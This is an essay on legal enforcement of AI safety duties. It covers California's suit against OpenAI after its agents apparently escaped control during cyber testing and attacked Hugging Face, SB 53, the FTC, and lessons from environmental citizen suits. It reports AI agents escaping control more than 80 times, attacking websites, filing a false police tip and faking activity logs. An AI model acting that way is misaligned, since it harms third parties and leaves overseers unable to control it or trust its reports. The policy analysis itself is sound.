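California's nuisance claim looks stronger than Florida's because it concerns an activity on the company's own premises that spilled over onto someone else's, which is much closer to a traditional nuisance. Florida is complaining about a lawful product, which Oklahoma's supreme court said nuisance law does not cover. California can also point to an actual attack, whereas Tamlyn Hunt's suit in Hawaii relied on possible harms. OpenAI could reply that one past attack on one company doesn't amount to a continuing danger to a whole community, which is presumably why California stresses the later incidents.

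*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 escapes from control as violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the judge instead counted a violation for every Californian who saw a misleading safety statement, a million readers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

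OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

### Why the suit relies on older law

California already had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, SB 53, but Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to be seeking its separate penalty. The title page of his complaint cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code section on abating nuisances, and the $2,500 penalties he seeks come from the UCL.

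SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the UCL treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). SB 53 prohibits failing to comply with a published framework, whether or not an incident follows.

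One likely reason for choosing the older laws is that officials had already said SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the attack. The act makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer is reportable even without an injury, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". That reading is debatable, since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive, and some agents faked parts of their activity logs. But at a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

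The legislature had made this outcome more likely with an amendment, recorded in the Assembly's analysis, that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law to cover conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

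The available remedies probably mattered as well. Even a clear breach of SB 53 would have brought only a penalty, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 is therefore useful to Bonta mainly as a source of duties and published promises that he can enforce under the UCL.

### What the investigation revealed

The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to its statement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

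The four advocacy groups, which sued four days before California did, had no subpoena power. In their complaint, Platkin LLP took its examples of escaped agents from news reports. The examples included an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Press reports can support a complaint, but a company can dispute them much more easily than a number it gave to a law enforcement office.

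The company, with its figure of 80, and the press may be counting different things, since Stan mentions a report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The admission also doesn't show how serious each escape was, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information. If the dispute goes on, a judge will have to decide how much the company must hand over. The state got a significant admission before it filed anything.

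Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to the Assembly's analysis, these summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot see the document that would be most relevant to an incident like the one in July, when the models were still inside the company.

### The Federal Trade Commission

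The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest federal counterpart to a state consumer protection office. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents from a company it suspects, and it can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything.

The FTC has used both powers on AI developers. In 2023 it demanded records from OpenAI about false statements by ChatGPT and the security of users' data. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to provide information about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. These inquiries covered consumer harm and competition, and the FTC did not use them to ask any developer to justify releasing a model despite a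 catastrophic risk.

A developer that lied about its safety testing could be liable under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering consumers' money in court. The FTC therefore often accepts an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

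A regulator can undo such an order after a change of administration. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the resulting order, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI.

### The case for leaving enforcement to officials

Supporters of public enforcement argue that an attorney general can weigh interests that a private plaintiff has no reason to consider, such as the burden a delayed release places on the millions of people who use these models. An official can overlook a trivial departure from a framework, accept a prompt repair instead of a penalty, or hold off on a suit that would expose security details. Voters can also remove an official who judges badly, a check they do not have on an advocacy group.

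The argument for a single enforcer fits SB 53 well. The frameworks the law requires are long technical documents that companies write themselves, and suits over every ambiguous sentence would encourage companies to promise as little as possible. A single enforcer can concentrate on serious breaches.

In 2026, ten attorneys general filed separate suits against the same company, with different demands about how it should build its models, so leaving enforcement to officials has not produced a uniform policy. Officials have not been especially cautious either. Florida, in its motion, asks for more than most private plaintiffs would dare to.

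Attorneys general also have limited resources. The California complaint lists eight state lawyers below Bonta, and they presumably have other cases. Florida has brought in a private law firm, Keller Postman. States often pay such firms a share of the money they recover, which can help a small office take on a rich defendant but gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment to better testing. Lawyers also need technical experts to judge whether a test environment was secure enough, and states have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

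Elections affect which cases seem worth bringing. Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states, and six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 held such an election 20 days later. Announcing the suit, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The timing doesn't make the claims weak, and simple partisanship doesn't explain them, since Arizona's attorney general and California's, Bonta, are Democrats and the others are Republicans. But harm to children is much easier to campaign on than poor monitoring of an unreleased model. California, whose case is about monitoring, sued 13 days after its own election.

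All ten states targeted the same company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face attack, and *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quoted the attorney general as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting with the most serious known case is a reasonable use of a small staff, but a rival with the same weaknesses may face no court order.

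Most such cases end in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that the measures did not bind the rest of the industry, although Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement can bring changes years before a final judgment would, but it leaves open whether the company broke the law, so the next plaintiff has no ruling to rely on. Florida has extra leverage in any negotiation with OpenAI because it had already widened its investigation of the company to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

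Federal bills to override state AI laws could also take some of these powers away.

### The Midas Project's complaint

An official can also decide not to sue. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over a new coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

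OpenAI denied breaking its framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work by itself for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore mainly about what one passage meant, and courts routinely settle such questions.

No court has resolved the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI. The complaint led to no publicly known enforcement action, and California's November suit centers on later events. Bonta's office may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, or it may have had more urgent work. It doesn't have to say which, and SB 53 doesn't allow the Midas Project to take the question to court itself.

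## How a citizen suit works and what one for AI would require

If the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of polluting a river, it would not have needed the attorney general to bring the case. Most major federal environmental laws let private people sue a violator when officials have not. Congress first allowed this in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and did the same in the Clean Water Act two years later.

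### The steps in a pollution case

Section 505 of the Clean Water Act lets "any citizen" sue a company that is violating a discharge limit. The act defines a citizen as a person or group whose interests the violation harms or may harm, a definition Congress meant to match the test in *Sierra Club v. Morton*. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act allows suits by "any person". Both sections also allow suits against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it fails to perform a mandatory duty.

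At least 60 days before suing, the plaintiff must usually notify the company, the state and the EPA in writing, identifying the limit that was violated, the activity that violated it, the place and the dates. This gives the company time to comply and officials time to act. Judges enforce this requirement strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), a case under a similar waste law, the Supreme Court ordered a suit dismissed for lack of notice even though the plaintiffs had already won at trial. A few violations, including building a major source of air pollution without a permit, need no waiting period.

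Officials can block the suit by bringing their own. If the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court, the citizen can generally only join that case. A judge decides whether the prosecution is diligent. In the dispute that became *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint against it and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge found this was not diligent and let the citizens sue.

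A citizen who wins gets no damages. The court can order the company to comply and to pay a civil penalty, which goes to the US Treasury. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) notes that under the Clean Air Act, up to $100,000 can instead go to projects that benefit health or the environment. The court can also make the company pay the plaintiff's lawyers and experts. The federal government gets 45 days to review a proposed consent judgment, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to trade away the public's claim for a private payment.

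### Why these cases are easy to prove

A factory that discharges into a river needs a permit, which typically sets numeric limits, such as a maximum amount of mercury per liter of wastewater. The factory must also sample its wastewater and report the results, often monthly, in documents that the public can read. A plaintiff can prove a violation by comparing the report with the permit. She doesn't have to show that the company was careless or that any fish died. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a refinery escape liability by arguing that sampling errors had made its reports wrong.

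The frontier AI laws have a rough counterpart to each of these documents. The safety framework takes the place of the permit, but the company writes it and can amend it. Some of its promises may depend on the company's judgment, such as a promise to apply whatever safeguards it considers sufficient. Others may be ambiguous, as OpenAI said of the passage the Midas Project relied on. Measurement is also harder. Chemists have standard methods for measuring mercury, but a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities can change with the tools and number of attempts testers allow.

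Incident reports are the closest equivalent to monitoring reports, but a developer files one only after something has gone wrong. California also exempts them from its public records law, so a plaintiff would probably learn of an incident from the press or an insider. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are more promising. If an auditor who had seen the unredacted documents reported that a developer had skipped a promised test, a plaintiff would have most of the evidence she needed.

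A few AI duties are as clear as a discharge limit, such as the duties to publish a framework and to report an incident within 15 days. But these are paperwork duties, which are among the hardest for a private person to enforce in federal court.

### Four Supreme Court cases applied to AI

If a legislature let anyone sue over a breach of the duties in SB 53, *Lujan* would limit the law's use in federal court, because a statute cannot give standing to people with no concrete injury of their own. Of three other cases about citizen suits, two would limit it further and one would help.

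In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that lie wholly in the past. A Virginia meatpacking plant had repeatedly exceeded its limits for chlorine and nitrogen between 1981 and 1984, and two environmental groups sued a few weeks after the last reported violation. The Court reasoned that the Act covers a company alleged "to be in violation", so citizens must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow citizen suits over past violations too, if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

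Many AI breaches would be over before anyone could sue. If the developer in the invented case released its model without the promised filter in March and added the filter in April, a suit filed in June would fail under the water act's wording. It would probably fail under the air act's wording too, unless the company had done the same thing before. If the company still hadn't published its framework, that would be a continuing violation.

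*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is a major obstacle for anyone suing to enforce a disclosure duty. A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals. An environmental group gave notice that it would sue, and the company filed the overdue forms before the group could do so. The Court assumed that the missing information had injured the group but held that none of the relief it sought would remedy that injury. Any penalties would go to the Treasury, an order against future violations would not help when none were threatened, and the group could not establish standing by seeking to recover the cost of the lawsuit.

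An AI developer could respond to a notice in the same way, by publishing its missing framework on the 59th day. Citizens would then get the document, but the notice period would work as a grace period, and they could enforce the duty in federal court only against a company that refused to comply.

*Laidlaw* is more helpful to plaintiffs. An incinerator in South Carolina exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, though the trial judge found no proof of harm to the river. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show injury to themselves, not to the environment. It was enough that members of the plaintiff groups had stopped fishing, swimming or picnicking by the river because they were reasonably concerned about the discharges. The Court also held that a penalty paid to the Treasury can remedy a plaintiff's injury, because it deters the company from continuing violations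 that were under way when the plaintiff sued.

A resident who avoids online banking because an AI model might attack her bank could try to rely on *Laidlaw* because she changed her plans, but she looks much more like the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. In *Laidlaw*, the mercury was certainly entering the river, and the plaintiffs used that river. The Court relied on that certainty in *Clapper* when it refused to treat the lawyers' fear of surveillance in the same way. Hugging Face would have a better claim because OpenAI's agents have already attacked it, and a penalty might prevent another attack if OpenAI were still running tests without the monitoring it had promised.

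### The same suit in state court

State legislatures can avoid most of these problems. *Gwaltney* interprets the wording of one statute, and the other three cases depend on Article III, which doesn't bind state courts. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about toxic chemicals, and anyone can sue "in the public interest" after giving 60 days' notice, even if they haven't been harmed themselves. If an AI law copied that rule, a California judge could fine the developer that published its framework on the 59th day.

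Illinois also looks favorable. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), its supreme court let a mother sue an amusement park for collecting her son's thumbprint without proper consent, although she alleged no harm beyond the breach. New York's courts generally expect an injury in fact, so the same statute might achieve less there.

### The NAACP's suit against xAI

The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch are already pursuing a citizen suit against an AI developer, xAI. The suit concerns air pollution from a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, not the safety of the company's models. The plant supplies electricity to Colossus 2, a data center that xAI uses for its chatbot Grok.

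The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later. Its complaint says that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 gas turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. It makes three claims. The first is that Mississippi's federally approved air plan required permits to build and run the turbines. The second is that the plant needed a stricter permit, with the best available pollution controls, because it could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, above the threshold of 250. The third is that the plant could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde, above the threshold of 10, and that the companies ignored the rules for hazardous pollutants.

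The plaintiffs establish injury much as those in *Laidlaw* did. One member is a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, worries about lung disease and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple farther away use their garden gazebo less and have talked about moving. The plaintiffs want the court to shut the turbines down until they have permits, order pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from August 1, 2025, to the day they sued could cost about $32 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

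Mississippi's environmental regulator sided with xAI before the suit began, telling the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, wrote in a May 2026 press release that the EPA had confirmed in January that large turbines of this kind need permits. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and in July it added that the EPA's administrator supported the request (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). The NAACP alleged in filings that the number of turbines had grown to 57 by then, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*.

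The Department of Justice argued that it could drop the case without the NAACP's agreement. It reasoned that the Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, that joining makes it a full party, and that a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has answered. It said any other reading would conflict with Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the power to enforce federal law. It also called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security". The NAACP replied that no court had ever accepted that the government has such a power, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026).

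Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on October 19. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that lets officials end a citizen suit on their own (Jones (2026), *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the case (Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

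On October 30 the judge also refused xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the plaintiffs had "statutory standing", meaning the act gave them a cause of action. She also held that the turbines were not mobile sources. The state regulator's opinion did not bind her, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). On Article II, she wrote that citizens who sue over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

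The court has not made a final ruling on whether xAI broke the law. In late November, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the case page of Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, listed nothing later than the October 30 decision. The constitutional question may go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges worried that citizen suits could usurp executive power, and seven disagreed, partly because the government had supported that suit.

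The case has got this far against the wishes of both the state and the federal government, which is when a citizen suit matters most. It also depended on evidence that outsiders could collect. The plaintiffs photographed the turbines from the air, used a thermal camera to show that at least nine were running, and obtained emails between xAI's consultant and the regulator. Outsiders could not use photographs to show that an AI developer had skipped a safety test.

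A citizen suit under a state AI law would avoid the Article II dispute, which is about who enforces federal law. A suit under a federal AI law would raise it, especially if the penalties went to the Treasury.

### What an AI citizen-suit law would need

A workable citizen-suit law for AI could adapt the environmental model, with several changes:

- Any resident should be able to sue in state court without proving an injury, because few people could prove one before a disaster. A federal law would have to rely on people with a stake of their own, such as customers or businesses that a model has attacked.
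- The law should list the duties that citizens can enforce, such as publishing a framework, running the tests it promises and reporting incidents on time. These are questions of fact, not of safety policy.
- Frameworks should name the test, the threshold, the safeguard and the deadline. Otherwise a developer could protect itself from suits by writing vaguely. It could still promise very little, so the legislature might also need to set a minimum.
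- Developers should have to publish audit findings and incident reports, after a delay and without details that would help attackers. Plaintiffs would otherwise depend on leaks.
- The law should cover past violations, including a first one, since a company can release a model without a safeguard and fix it within weeks.
- Sixty days' notice is reasonable for a missing document but too long for a dangerous release, since the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. The law should allow an immediate suit in an emergency, and keep the notice confidential if it describes a security weakness.
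- Late compliance should reduce the penalty without canceling it, or companies will wait for a notice before publishing anything.
- A diligent government case should block a citizen suit, so that a company doesn't face two cases over one breach. Official silence should not. The law should also state whether the attorney general can end a citizen's case, which the Clean Air Act failed to do clearly enough to prevent the fight in Mississippi.
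- Judges should be able to order a developer to keep its promises, including by withdrawing a model until the promised filter is in place, because a fine alone may not achieve that.
- A losing developer should pay the plaintiff's legal costs, because a plaintiff who receives no damages has no other way to fund the case. Courts should be able to charge a plaintiff who brings a frivolous one.
- The attorney general should review settlements, so that a plaintiff can't threaten a suit and then drop it in return for a private payment.

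## What environmental citizen suits have achieved

Americans have been able to sue polluters under federal environmental law for more than fifty years, so a legislature considering citizen suits against AI developers has a long record to study. But nobody has kept that record carefully, and the main counts stop in 2016. *No Accounting for Accountability?* (Reddy 2022) describes the debate over these suits as "often woefully lacking in supporting data". The available counts still show that citizen suits are rarer than most people on either side assume.

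### How many suits there are

Before 1980, environmental groups filed fewer than ten citizen suits a year against polluting companies under the Clean Water Act, according to Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*. The suits became common when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. The EPA, which has to refer a case to the Justice Department to get it into court, referred 184 cases in 1979 but only 47 in 1982. The notices that citizens must send before suing rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) cite both the referral and notice figures in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*.

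*Now More Than Ever* (May, 2003) has the most detailed count, compiled from EPA and Justice Department records. Citizens sent 4,578 notices of intent to sue from 1995 to May 2003, or about 540 a year. Far fewer cases reached a judge. From 1995 to 2001, the Justice Department logged 336 citizen suits against polluters under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, about 48 a year. It also reviewed 278 consent decrees, settlements that a judge turns into binding orders.

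Adding up May's yearly figures shows a sharp difference between the two laws:

| | Clean Water Act | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' notices to polluters, 1995–2002 | 1,371 | 143 |
| Cases the EPA referred to the Justice Department, 1995–2002 | 631 | 765 |
| Consent decrees won by citizens, 1995–2001 | 256 | 22 |
| Consent decrees won by the Justice Department, 1995–2001 | 225 | 335 |

Citizens won slightly more consent decrees than the federal government did under the Clean Water Act, but the government won 15 times as many as citizens did under the Clean Air Act. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun attribute the difference mainly to how hard it is for outsiders to verify a breach of an air permit, which is more complicated than a water permit.

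Citizen suits look much less important compared with everything regulators do. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun used Justice Department records of 5,612 environmental cases from 2001 to 2016 and filled gaps from a legal database. They estimated that citizens brought roughly 80 suits a year against polluters under the water, air and hazardous waste laws. Federal officials issued about 2,500 formal enforcement orders a year under the major pollution laws, so there were about 3% as many citizen suits as orders. This doesn't contradict May's figures, because officials issue most of their orders without going to court.

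Counts of these suits differ. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found 784 suits under the Clean Water Act alone in 16 years, or 49 a year. Gardner matched EPA records of 2,907 notices of intent to sue, from 2003 to 2012, with court filings and found that 1,108 had led to a suit, more than twice that rate. He considers the Justice Department's records badly incomplete. Even his figure is small compared with the about 19,000 facilities that have permits to discharge into American waters.

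### Who sues, and where

In the early 1980s, a few national organizations dominated environmental citizen suits, taking part in 90% of the water cases in a 1984 study by the Environmental Law Institute. But small groups filed 60% of the 287 citizen suits from 1995 to 2000 that Kristi Smith studied, and large groups filed 12%, according to Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's summary.

Many of the plaintiffs nevertheless sue repeatedly. In Gardner's data, more than a third of the notices came from groups that sent at least 50 over the ten years. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance had filed 40% of the California suits in their sample, and two groups had filed about three-quarters of those in Washington State.

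May attributes about a third of citizen suits to plaintiffs who aren't environmentalists, including companies, landowners, developers and states. In 1999 several oil companies, including Shell, sent notices to almost every city clerk in California.

It is harder to say whom citizens usually sue, because the answer depends on which laws one includes. Fewer than one in six of the notices in May's count went to a federal agency. The rest went to companies and to state and local governments, which often run sewage plants. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, by contrast, found that only 18% of suits were enforcement cases against private parties and that nearly all the others challenged the federal government. Their count included suits under laws on endangered species and environmental reviews, where the government is the natural defendant, as well as challenges by companies and trade groups to the EPA's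 rules. Their 18% is therefore a share of environmental litigation in general, and it probably understates how much of environmental groups' own work consists of suing polluters.

The suits are unevenly spread across the country. California and Washington accounted for about 40% of the suits against polluters in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's sample. Washington had 148 cases of all kinds under the pollution laws in 16 years, while Texas had fewer than 25, even though it has about five times as many facilities with pollution permits. In a separate count for 2007 to 2016, Michigan had no water suits and New Jersey had one.

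Adelman and Reilly-Diakun tested possible explanations for this pattern. The best predictors were the number of environmental groups in a state and whether the state was in the Ninth Circuit, whose judges have a reputation for sympathy to such plaintiffs. A state near the top for environmental groups could expect 49 cases over the period, compared with 11 for the median state. The strictness of government enforcement made no detectable difference. Gardner found that more environmental groups in a county also meant more notices, except in places with conservative appeals courts, where additional groups had no effect.

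### What plaintiffs win

Many citizen suits end in a settlement. Smith put the share at 52%. Mark Ryan's 2017 study of 567 water suits against non-federal defendants found that virtually all had ended in consent decrees. That figure is probably too high because it comes from Justice Department records, and the department must by law review settlements but has less reason to hear about suits that fail. Gardner, who used court data, found that plaintiffs got a settlement, consent decree or favorable judgment in roughly half of the cases they filed.

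Gardner found that the most experienced groups sued after as many as 56% of their notices, compared with about 32% for people who had sent only one. But the experienced groups succeeded in only about 50% of their cases, compared with about 70% for first-timers. Gardner suggests that first-timers are less willing to file a speculative case.

Plaintiffs do best when the duty is to meet a simple deadline. The Endangered Species Act sets deadlines for federal officials to decide whether to protect a species. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 141 suits over missed deadlines between 2005 and 2015. The plaintiffs won a settlement or a court order in 104 of them and dropped another 31, and courts dismissed only six.

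The penalties are usually small. Penalties from water and air settlements between 1996 and 2001 total about $1.2 million in May's figures, which omit one year. From 1999 to 2001, citizens' settlements brought in less than $600,000 in penalties, while the EPA obtained about $228 million in court penalties under the same two laws. A case that goes to judgment can cost the defendant much more. In 2003 a judge fined New York City $5.75 million for sending polluted reservoir water into a trout stream, after a trial in which law students represented the plaintiffs.

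In citizens' settlements from 1999 to 2001, polluters paid for environmental projects, such as restoring a damaged river, with a stated value of $9.4 million, about 17 times the penalties. The largest cost to a defendant is probably the work needed to comply, but none of the studies of citizen suits gives a total for it. In the federal government's water cases in 2001, that work was worth $209 million, compared with $18 million in penalties.

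### Effects on polluters and officials

It is hard to tell whether citizen suits have reduced pollution. May credits them with preventing billions of pounds of it but doesn't cite a measurement. A notice may also persuade a company to fix a problem before anyone sues, and court records would not show that.

Researchers have made more progress on how regulators react. If private plaintiffs do what officials would have done anyway, their suits add little. Checking whether officials are less active where citizens sue could easily mislead, because both tend to pursue the worst polluters. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to avoid this problem by using differences between courts. A sympathetic court makes a citizen suit more attractive but should not otherwise affect how often an inspector visits a plant. If officials behave differently where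 courts favor citizen suits, the suits are a plausible cause.

Langpap and Shimshack found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor plants more but to impose significantly fewer sanctions. Officials apparently left more of the punishment to private plaintiffs. *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap 2007) had predicted something like this with a theoretical model. In the model, a regulator with limited enforcement power uses all of it when the expected penalty from citizen suits is low, and relies more on citizens as that penalty rises.

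This is the best causal evidence available, but it comes from only 54 water cases against publicly owned sewage plants, and a regulator may treat a town differently from a company. The finding also leaves the overall effect on polluters uncertain, because more inspections should encourage compliance while fewer official penalties should discourage it.

Later evidence is mixed. Gardner studied how officials influence citizens, rather than the reverse. In states with many environmental groups, notices were somewhat more common where the EPA had found fewer violations, so the groups did fill some gaps. But lawsuits cost much more than notices, and experienced groups were far more likely to turn a notice into a suit where the EPA was already imposing heavy penalties. They may have been using the agency's evidence, or they may have thought its penalties too low. First-timers did not respond to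 what the EPA was doing.

Regulators have been fairly positive about citizen suits. *Citizen Suit Enforcement Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (Sato, 2011) reviewed 60 notices that California's water regulators received between March 2009 and June 2010. Sato directed enforcement at the State Water Resources Control Board, which concluded that the suits generally did not interfere with its work and mostly concerned violations it lacked the staff to pursue. The sample was small, and a regulator's opinion of its own enforcement is not a controlled test, but the board would have had good reason to complain if the suits had interfered with its work.

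The endangered species suits interfered more seriously with agency work. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to postpone other legal duties to meet the deadlines it had agreed to in settlements, and by September 2016 it had nearly 600 overdue decisions. It isn't obvious that wildlife suffered as a result. In a 2010 study, the law professor Eric Biber and the biologist Berry Brosi found that the species in these suits were under greater threat than the ones the agency had chosen itself.

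### The criticisms and the replies

Greve's *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* (1990) makes the best-known case against citizen suits. It argues that the suits mainly benefit the advocacy groups that bring them, which choose easy cases against industry and get part of their funding from the proceeds. It also claims that these groups almost never sue governments, but later counts contradict this. Smith found that a third of the defendants were public bodies.

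Greve's complaint that environmental groups pick easy cases is harder to dismiss. More than 85% of the groups' suits against polluters in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's sample came under the water act, where the company's own reports supply the evidence. They reply that these groups win more often than other plaintiffs, which suggests the groups choose cases carefully. But a group that looked for easy cases would also win often. They add that environmental groups recovered their lawyers' fees in only 17% of cases, but that figure comes mainly from suits against the federal government, while Greve was writing about suits against companies.

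Gardner's results are a better answer to the claim that experienced groups bring only easy cases, because such groups should then win more often than amateurs, and they won less often. Even an easy case may not be trivial. Officials told the Environmental Law Institute in the 1980s that many notices concerned violations that deserved action but had escaped the EPA's attention or fallen outside its priorities.

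The settlement projects create a conflict of interest, because a plaintiff can agree to a lower penalty in return for a project that she favors. Gardner describes projects that environmental groups supervised themselves, and considers them an informal substitute for the bounty that Congress refused to put in the water act. The argument for the projects is that the money helps the river instead of going to the Treasury. The Justice Department can object to a bad settlement, but May reports that its review has little practical effect and that it is hard to check whether the projects work.

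Groups mostly sue in places with strong support for environmental protection. This is a fairly good reply to another of the critics' worries, that unelected groups will impose their priorities on communities that don't share them. But the same pattern undermines the main argument for citizen suits, that they make up for weak enforcement. *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) likewise found little evidence, in 15 years of cases under two other environmental laws, that the suits had checked lax administrations. The surge in suits in the early 1980s remains the best evidence that they sometimes do.

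### What carries over to AI

Congress allowed citizen suits partly because it thought the EPA could never watch every polluter. That reason is weak for AI, because the frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen developers and even a small office can read a dozen safety frameworks. A better reason to allow suits against AI developers is that officials may know about a breach and not want to act, perhaps because the company is important to the state's economy. The environmental record offers only limited evidence that private plaintiffs would step in when that happens.

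Geography should be less of a problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, and Microsoft and Amazon in Washington, the two states where citizens most often sue polluters. But environmental suits depend heavily on established groups that bring them year after year, and AI safety has few organizations with any litigation experience.

Each AI developer would also be sued far more often than a typical water permit holder, because there are few developers and every group interested in AI safety would be watching the same ones. On the counts above, the average permit holder can expect a citizen suit once every 170 to 390 years. Several groups might sue an AI developer over a single breach. Critics of environmental citizen suits wrongly predicted a very large number of suits, but that fear is more reasonable for a company as prominent as OpenAI.

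Evidence is likely to be the main obstacle to citizen suits against AI developers. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act have similar rules on citizen suits, but citizens sent nearly ten times as many notices of intent to sue under the Clean Water Act, which made violations easy to see. A developer's internal evaluations are even harder for an outsider to check than a factory's air emissions. Unless the law requires developers to publish detailed test results or audits, AI suits will probably follow the Clean Air Act pattern, with officials bringing most of the cases and citizens suing over breaches visible from outside, such as a missing safety framework.

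If the endangered species cases are a guide, suits over missing documents and late reports would often succeed, provided the plaintiffs could get around the standing problems in federal court. The same cases also suggest that such suits could take safety staff away from testing models. The Fish and Wildlife Service put the duties that plaintiffs could enforce ahead of its other duties, and a developer might do the same by giving its safety staff more paperwork.

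Langpap and Shimshack's result raises a different concern, because it suggests that regulators left breaches at some sewage plants to private groups. If an attorney general did the same with an AI developer's breach, the case would proceed without the state's power to demand documents before suing. California used that power to get its admission from OpenAI.

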